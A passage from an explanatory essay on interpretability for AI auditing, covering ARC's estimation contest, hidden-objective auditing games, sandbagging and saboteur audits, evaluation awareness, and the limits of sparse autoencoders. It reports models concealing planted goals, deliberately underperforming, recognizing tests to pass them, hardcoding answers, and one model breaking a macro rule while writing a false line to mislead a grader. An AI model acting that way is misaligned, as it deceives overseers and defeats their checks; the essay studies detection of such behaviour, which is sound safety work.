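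Purely analytic methods did much worse at this depth. In one entrant's tests, the error of ARC's third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as depth repeatedly doubled, and the fourth-order version used up 61.5 gigabytes of memory at 16 layers. The main cause seems to be that an error in the estimated means neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through a layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. Several entrants independently ran into the same problem.

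Team Puffi made the most progress against it, according to jamesrahenry. Its analytic estimator regenerates an approximation of the fourth-order statistics at each layer from at most four patterns, so it never stores the full table. This cut the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. The remaining error was about eight times that of structured sampling on the same networks, which implies that the error of ARC's method was about 35 times that of structured sampling.

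Another entrant found that the simpler second-order estimates were consistently a little too high. Multiplying them by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third and made them as accurate as ARC's third-order method with one five-hundredth of the compute. Nobody has derived this number from the theory. A contestant can use the correction without knowing why it works, but ARC wants estimates that follow from an explanation. If a correction has only been measured on random networks, we have no reason to expect it to hold on a trained one.

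Combining sampling with analytic calculation gave better results. Team Puffi's strongest documented entry samples the whole network and also calculates the averages analytically through the ninth layer, where the calculation is still accurate. The difference between the calculated and sampled averages at that layer shows part of the sampling error, which the program uses to correct the final estimate. This reduced the squared error by about 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%) and helped on 34 of the 50 test networks. An analytic estimate that is far too inaccurate by layer 32 can still be useful at layer 9, as long as a complete sampling run covers the rest.

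To measure how much an estimator could still improve, an entrant called trim_qewas replaced quantities inside it with their true values. With perfect means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would score about 40% better than Team Puffi's best documented entry. The statistics that ARC's simpler methods track therefore contain enough information to compete with the published samplers, and the hard part is calculating them accurately through 32 layers. Even with perfect statistics, the estimator would not have matched the top of the public leaderboard at the time. Two entries there had errors far lower than any published technique could explain, and the final public rescoring removed them without a technical explanation.

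Phase 2 should suit analytic methods better. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of one early entry, reports that the new networks have a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. Their ratio of depth to width is one to 64, which is an eighth of the ratio in Phase 1 and the same as in the four-layer networks that Wu and colleagues handled well. The entry combines three parts analytic estimate with one part sampling estimate and reports an error about 25% below its baseline. This is consistent with ARC's account of how width and depth affect the error, but it is one unreviewed result on the public test networks.

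### What kinds of partial progress these are

Wu and Hilton's last-layer method is partial and too rough for a safety limit, but it could still use little compute to give a first look at a long list of outputs. More runs would not make it accurate enough for more than that, because the missing explanation is what limits its accuracy.

The wide-network paper succeeds fully, but only on a restricted class of networks, those with random weights. Its estimates for these networks are accurate enough to use, even for fairly rare events, but such networks cannot have learned to deceive anyone. AlgZoo shows that even in small networks, a little learned structure is enough to leave ARC without a full explanation.

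The contest has mostly produced by-products. Its structured sampling methods are better ways to average the output of a particular kind of random network, whether or not ARC's program succeeds. The analytic correction at layer 9 is closer to ARC's goal, because it uses the working part of a calculation that fails as a complete estimate. A developer might eventually do something similar with a trained model by calculating what is well understood and sampling the rest. For very rare failures, though, the sampled part would still have to include some trace of the failure.

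Pernice and Aranguri's method changes what partial progress toward a mechanistic estimate is worth, although it is not itself such progress. Where developers have a version of the model that fails often, a white-box estimator now has to outperform this method, which needs up to 30 times fewer replies than naive sampling. A white-box estimator would be distinctively useful where no available version fails and no search finds a failing input, but ARC has yet to demonstrate such an estimate on a trained network.

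## What partial interpretability has done for auditing and debugging

Researchers have already used unfinished interpretability methods on AI models before their release. They first did so about three years after the GPT-2 circuit of 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists some of the steps in between. In 2023, researchers explained how toy models do modular arithmetic, and by mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in a production model, audited a model with a planted flaw, and used a steering method before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, they added tools that describe a model's internal values in ordinary words, and researchers began larger experiments to measure how much such tools help.

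Researchers can test interpretability tools by comparing auditors who have them with auditors who don't. The results are easier to grade than a plausible explanation, because an audit either finds the flaw or misses it.

### A planted objective

In an auditing game, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, by catering to their biases. They planted the goal partly with synthetic documents, then trained the model not to reveal it. Three of the four teams of investigators found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

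One technique from the game gets around the concealment without looking inside the model. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in the assistant's replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent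 to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so its score may be higher than it would be on a new game. An outside auditor would rarely be able to search a company's training data.

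A newer tool removed the need for that search. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a set of internal values in English, and a second copy to rebuild the values from the description alone. They measure the result by

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

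where $h$ stands for the original values, $\hat h$ for the rebuilt ones and $\bar h$ for the average. A perfect description would score 1, and a description no more useful than the average would score 0. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8 at a single layer. Auditing agents with this tool found the cause of the 2025 model's misbehavior more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data.

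The descriptions are unreliable. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. An auditor can therefore use the tool to get ideas but has to confirm them by other means.

Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find this way. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to keep a particular word secret. An auditor can often discover the word by looking for concepts that are active just as the model starts to reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Narrow training of this kind leaves conspicuous traces inside the model, but a flaw that developed over the whole of training might not.

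### Audits with and without the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Each was then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The weaker method used examples of successful concealment, and the stronger one also penalized examples of confession.

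An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. For that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, the target continued each one as plain text, and the agent read the results. Similar tools based on prefilling and on writing the user's messages reached 51.6% and 53.2%. When the agent had to write the inputs for these three techniques itself, they did no better than chat.

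Five other tools used the model's internal values. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from demonstrations. Each of these four groups contains 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

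That average includes one harmful tool, which steered the model toward honesty and had a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehavior, so the agent pursued false leads. Two other tools, a different steering method and a model trained to answer questions about internal activations (an activation oracle), each beat chat on eight of the 14 behaviors.

One behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of the model with this behavior, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

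Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped, but the tool that had the model write users' messages found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The autoencoder and the activation oracle examined the model on only 50 generic prompts. If none of those came from an Anthropic researcher, the mechanism behind the favoritism may never have activated.

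The agent also failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. The benchmark therefore measures how useful the tools are to a particular agent, and they could be more useful to an expert. The same applies to the outside methods, which were useful only with a second model's help.

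No tool of either kind helped much on the hardest group, the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing; the largest improvement over chat was 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups a naturally deceptive model would most resemble.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the agent never has to conclude that a model is sound. In a real audit, most suspicions will be wrong. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built this difficulty into a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The team that built the models could also include harmless ones designed to provoke false alarms. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password, which proved that it still had the ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators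 who could only query the models were unable to identify the sandbaggers. This doesn't show that access to the models' internals would have been enough.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so this supports only the claim that Anthropic's audits would catch a model that made little effort to hide.

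### Behavior that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools help with behavior that arose naturally. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. The investigator then varied the prompt and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

One example is a coding error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A script defined a function called randomNum with parameters named "max" and "min". The function did not use them as their names suggest, so randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

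The researchers turned thousands of such edits into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would substantially change the behavior. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The researchers scored predictions by the chance that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one. On Gemma, across all the settings they tried, adding a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

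The test is unlikely to have been rigged against the tools, since the researchers who ran it had helped develop two of the three, and all three had done well in earlier auditing games. The predictor did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, a description of the internal values mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names were the cause. In other cases the tools misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact, and these errors offset the gains.

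The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not that the feature caused the behavior. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. An engineer needs that link to find out why a model made a particular mistake, though an auditor can look for something out of place without it.

The experiment allowed the predictor to read internal values but not to change them, because changing them would have been close to running the edit and looking at the answer. It therefore provides little evidence about steering or about circuits, which researchers test by intervention. It also covers only behavior that someone can explain by editing a prompt. For such behavior, prompt editing is a strong alternative to interpretability. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars in fees for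 the investigating model and required no understanding of the network's internals.

### Models that recognize a test

Prompt editing works less well when the suspected cause is the model's belief that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's pragmatic team introduces its approach with the example of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. It had become much better at recognizing the tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

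Anthropic's researchers looked for a pattern in the model's internal values that tracked this recognition. The method that worked best used the difference between those values on just two contrasting prompts as a direction. Subtracting that direction while the model ran weakened the recognition, and the model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, worked no better.

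The researchers had found one direction out of thousands and did not know how the model used it, but that was enough to show that Anthropic could not take the 0% at face value. The 8% is less informative. The rate without any recognition could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed recognition, or lower, because steering can have side effects.

More realistic tests, which don't require looking inside the model, could in principle have done the same job. The DeepMind team thinks it will be very difficult to make them realistic enough, at least in the long run. Steering does not depend on tests that the model mistakes for real use, so this is probably the best case so far for partial interpretability.

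By 2026, Anthropic was also auditing models for signs that they recognized a test without saying so. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the natural language autoencoder's output described the model as treating the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

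Nobody can check such a description directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether their measure moved accordingly. It rose on known tests and fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't establish what the model believed in any single transcript.

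An auditor who only read the model's reasoning would have missed most of its suspicion that it was being watched. Comparing its behavior on realistic and unrealistic versions of the same test might have revealed a difference, but only if the suspicion changed what the model did. In the blackmail test, the model could behave well because it had good values or because it suspected someone was watching, and an auditor couldn't tell which from its behavior alone.

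During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was given a task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Anyone who read the script could have caught the false declaration, but the audit's descriptions of the model's activations also indicated that it was reasoning about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead the grader. If that is right, the line was a deliberate trick, which is more worrying than a careless mistake and calls for a different response.

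This kind of finding is the most valuable and the hardest to confirm. Karvonen and colleagues observe that in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 (the safety reports published with the models), Anthropic mostly uses interpretability on questions without a known answer, and hedges most of the examples accordingly. The tools have failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to take that hedging seriously.

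### Tracing an error to its cause

Developers can check a diagnosis more easily when it leads back to the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word wasn't needed to trigger it, since the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The natural language autoencoder's output referred to Russian even before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's first language as Russian.

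In all five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. This suggested a mistake in the training data. Someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the answers as they were, which would teach the model to guess a user's native language from weak clues. The researchers looked for such data and found it. They then knew which examples to correct, even though they had explained almost nothing about how the model produces Russian.

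In another case, the same model did a sum with a calculator tool the testers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Auditors asked whether it was being deceptive. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and later relied on that instead of the tool's result. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead.

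The auditors checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each autoencoder feature affects one output. The graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, these features from the earlier calculation had more influence than a feature for 92 from the tool's result. The graph covers only this one answer, which was the one the auditors wanted to explain.

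In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same plan in a text description of Opus 4.6's internal values. They edited the description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, converted the edited text back into internal values, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme should change if the description had captured the plan. It did about half the time, and the new lines usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the new lines were odd, so the edit had evidently not replaced the whole plan.

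Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these diagnoses required looking inside the models. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have seen the published results, and asked for their five best hypotheses. The table shows in how many of ten attempts the published cause ranked first or in the top three. In the last case, a model kept stating a wrong answer after its own reasoning had reached the right one, apparently because it had memorized a wrong answer in training.

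| Behavior | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

This counts against the common argument that interpretability is mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. But the people who wrote the descriptions had the benefit of hindsight. They already knew the causes, and deciding which details of a strange behavior matter can be much of the work. A list of five guesses also has to be narrowed to one. That was easy for the wrong-language replies, because someone could search the training data for each suspected mistake. The calculator case could also be tested from outside the model. If the model was relying on its own early answer, then given a sum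 too hard to do while reading, it should have no such answer and report the tool's result instead.

A good investigator without access to the model's internals could probably have reached the same diagnosis of these bugs. The internal evidence may have helped the researchers reach it sooner, and it gave them additional support that did not depend on how they had worded their prompts. No experiment has yet measured how much time such evidence saves.

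### A prediction about training

A partial theory of how models reason has also led to a new training method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes that a model keeps a small set of concepts available for both reasoning and speech, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the idea from a theory of the human brain and take no position on whether models have experiences.

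To find these concepts, they measure how a small change in the internal values at one point would affect what the model says there and later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the values at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the last layer's values at the same or a later position, they calculate the average

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

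over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a set of internal values by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that those values dispose the model to say. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

In two models with planted flaws, the lens found words related to those flaws. The lists included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model inclined to write malicious code. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during alignment tests. When the corresponding patterns were removed, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This agrees with the Sonnet 4.5 result, using a different method with the same risk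 of side effects.

The theory predicts that if a model reasons with concepts it is ready to talk about, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it thinks when it isn't interrupted. Few people would have guessed this from behavior alone. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train it on the ethical behavior itself. Its behavior nevertheless improved in the same situations without the interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. Removing the patterns for those words largely reversed the improvement.

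That last step matters most because training a model to talk about ethics might improve its behavior for many reasons, and the improvement alone would not favor this theory over the others. The gain mostly disappeared along with the patterns, so the patterns probably produced it. Anyone could now use the training method without looking inside a model.

The account is still very incomplete. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it does not cover most of the model's features. When the features it does cover are suppressed, the model can still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. An auditor might therefore hope to catch a plan that takes several steps of deliberate thought, but the lens might not detect a harmful habit that the model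 carries out automatically.

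## Where partial interpretability falls short

An auditor who has confirmed a dangerous mechanism in a model can rely on that finding without understanding the rest of the network. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have a dangerous mechanism in a part of the network that nobody has explained. Most of the audits that succeeded in 2025 and 2026 did so by finding something, but a developer about to release a model needs to know whether anything is left to find.

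### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an audit has a 90% chance of recognizing each dangerous mechanism in a model, independently of the others. If the model has one such mechanism, the audit will miss it 10% of the time. If the model has five, the audit will almost certainly find at least one, since the chance of missing all five is one in 100,000. But the chance of missing at least one is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%, and in those cases the model would still be dangerous after developers fixed everything the audit found. To get that chance below 1%, the audit would need a 99.8% chance of recognizing each mechanism.

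The five mechanisms might all be hard to recognize for the same reason, for example because the auditor's tool cannot represent any of them. In the extreme case, the audit finds either all five or none, and it finds none one time in ten, instead of the one time in 100,000 expected if the misses were independent. A hidden shared cause can mislead an auditor much as it misleads an estimator.

Auditors usually don't know their detection rate either. They can estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many they find. If they find 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 78% to 97%, so the chance of missing at least one of five mechanisms could be from about 16% to 71%. This range assumes planted flaws are as easy to find as flaws that arise naturally in training.

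How much a clean audit result should reassure developers depends heavily on the audit's detection rate. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model contains one dangerous mechanism. A clean result should lower that to about 2.4% if the audit catches 90% of such mechanisms, but only to about 16% if it catches 25%. If the audit finds the mechanism and the developers confirm it, they know the model is dangerous at either detection rate.

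### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Interpretability researchers have put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, and the best-documented disappointments concern them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether autoencoders are useful for the practical task of detecting prompts written to get help with something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

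Researchers trained classifiers on the internal values of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some were linear probes, which could use every value at a given layer, and others could use only a few autoencoder features. The researchers then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises. They expected the classifiers using autoencoder features to do better there, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

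Instead, the linear probe did better than the autoencoder features on unfamiliar data. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time, even on that data. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

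Another measurement by Smith and colleagues matters more for audits. Anyone who looks only at an autoencoder's features misses whatever it fails to rebuild of the model's internal values. To measure the effect of this loss, they trained linear probes on the rebuilt values. The loss lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, roughly 20 times as much. An auditor who checked the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would have greatly underestimated how much it missed.

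The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because one of the most useful autoencoder features seemed to respond to question marks. If they had not fixed the data, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. The researchers also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won, since "harmful intent" may combine many concepts and depend on the judgment of whoever labels the prompts.

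Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders occasionally did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find problems in the data, such as the one with the question marks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

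Smith and colleagues considered each of these failures weak evidence against autoencoders, because nobody knows which tasks suit autoencoders best. The small number of successes troubled them more. If autoencoders were a major advance, they reasoned, researchers should not have had such trouble finding tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reconcile the failures with the successes much as Nanda's team did, by arguing that autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. That would help auditors, who usually don't know what flaw they are looking for. But in the AuditBench comparison, where the investigating agent didn't know the flaw either, the best tools did not use the model's internals.

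### Rare features are the easiest to miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data to test whether they could recover its known features. The researchers had created 3,200 features and packed them into 100 dimensions. The most common features were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

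All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Autoencoders learn by reducing their average error, and a rarely active feature contributes very little to it.

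A mechanism that causes harm only after an unusual signal would probably depend on rare features. An autoencoder could therefore recover nearly half of a model's features and still almost certainly miss the one that matters. ARC's hypothetical "lethality" feature would be easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose an audit catches 99% of common mechanisms and 5% of rare ones. If auditors measured its detection rate on common mechanisms, they would be far too confident about the rare ones.

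Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on two real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normally trained autoencoders with ones in which they had fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on three standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
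| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is strong evidence against using these scores to show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, but weaker evidence that autoencoders learn nothing. In one version, each feature's direction could move from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) That leaves room for learning, because a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

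Claims about control have also weakened. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report that changing a model through autoencoder features seemed efficient, but that this advantage disappeared, and then reversed, when they compared the method fairly with ordinary steering.

### Explanations for a quarter of prompts

Attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a single output, produced some of the most detailed accounts of a working language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

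The graphs are limited partly because they describe a substitute for the model. The researchers trained 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons, which are harder to interpret. They copied the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Wherever the substitute's internal values differed from the original's, they added a correction called an error node, which they cannot interpret. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, which they test by changing features in that model.

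When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin", and the graph showed "Texas" as an intermediate step. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento", which is convincing evidence that the model used that step. But the graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Nearly every prompt they studied had several routes running in parallel, so developers who found and removed one route to a dangerous action could leave another in place.

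One bias of a model trained to please reward models was to put chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". The graph showed only a weak route to this answer through the expected source, features representing the reward models' biases. Stronger routes ran through ordinary features for things like herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor who tried only that experiment would have found a real cause but missed most of the mechanism.

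Failing to find a plan inside a model can be weak evidence that the model has none. Researchers studying how a language model writes poetry found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have had no plan, or their tools may not have had a feature for the planned word, and they could not tell which. An auditor who looked for a plan to deceive and found none would face the same problem.

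Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their own methods would miss an important problem, so failing to find one would justify only a "very modest update" toward thinking that a model is safe. A graph can be unsatisfying and still reveal something suspicious, so the one-quarter figure is not a detection rate. Newer tools that describe internal values in ordinary words can be used on many more prompts, but they did not improve predictions in the 2026 test on naturally arising behavior, so their wider coverage doesn't yet justify much more confidence in a result that shows no problem.

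### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers currently discover jailbreaks by trying them, and he thought that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". Many people similarly argue that interpretability looks like the reliable way to catch deception, because a capable model can fake good behavior, but faking its own internal computation seems much harder.

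Nanda once believed that interpretability could reliably detect deception where behavioral tests could not. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who make this case hold behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. His tools make errors and miss things, and he has no independent record of what a network is doing to check them against. He guesses that deception belongs to the tidy, understandable part of a network. He does not know whether auditors would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the available tools cannot read.

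Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not expect current lines of research to achieve this for superintelligent systems, whether researchers look inside the models or only test their behavior. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research, since they might make breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail.

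One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new model from only the parts they understood and leave out anything hidden in the other 0.1%. Another reader liked the principle but said that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda doubted that the approach would work even at 99.9%, because the parts researchers thought they understood might carry extra information in the exact strengths of their features, and many individually sensible rules might combine to do something nobody expected.

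A different reader argued that interpretability doesn't need to find every deceptive mechanism. This reader thinks successive models will tend to become either more honest, because each helps align the next, or more deceptive while hiding it. If so, researchers would need to know only whether deception was rising or falling, which would be much easier than finding every mechanism. But a falling measurement could also mean that the models were getting better at hiding from the tool.

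Nanda proposes using interpretability as one of several layers of defense. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and an interpretability check catches only 40% of the ones they miss. Together they miss 6%, so the check removes two-fifths of the remaining risk even though it would be useless as the only defense. But if it catches only models that the tests already catch, it adds nothing, however well it scores by itself.

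The layers may fail in different cases. For example, a model that recognizes tests might pass all of them, but a probe could still detect that recognition. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every conversation, so developers can use them to choose which ones to check with a slower method that takes more compute. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes."

A probe can detect a concept without showing how the network uses it, so this layer barely depends on reverse-engineering. A probe detects only what its developers thought to train it on. For unexpected flaws, Nanda would still use tools such as autoencoders to suggest explanations that other methods could check. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than about relying on it when it finds nothing.

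### Whether interpretability has to beat simpler methods

The poor results against simple probes support Hilton's remark that interpretability has done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Google DeepMind now similarly thinks researchers should judge even ambitious interpretability work by its results on tasks, not by how closely a tool approximates a network.

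Vaintrob objected that Darwin would fail this test, and so would Einstein, whose theory of relativity would have counted as unproductive until the atomic bomb. He preferred to ask whether researchers had learned how networks work inside or had made falsifiable predictions from some principle. He thought they clearly had, since they had strong evidence that networks store meaningful features in superposition and roughly understood some circuits for arithmetic and copying.

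Another participant was unimpressed by superposition, arguing that anyone could have predicted, without looking inside a network, that it represents more things than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers had raised the hope that each neuron might have a single meaning, which the participant considered a worse guess than expecting networks to be hard to take apart. Vaintrob replied that he had not expected autoencoder features to be easier to understand than those from principal component analysis.

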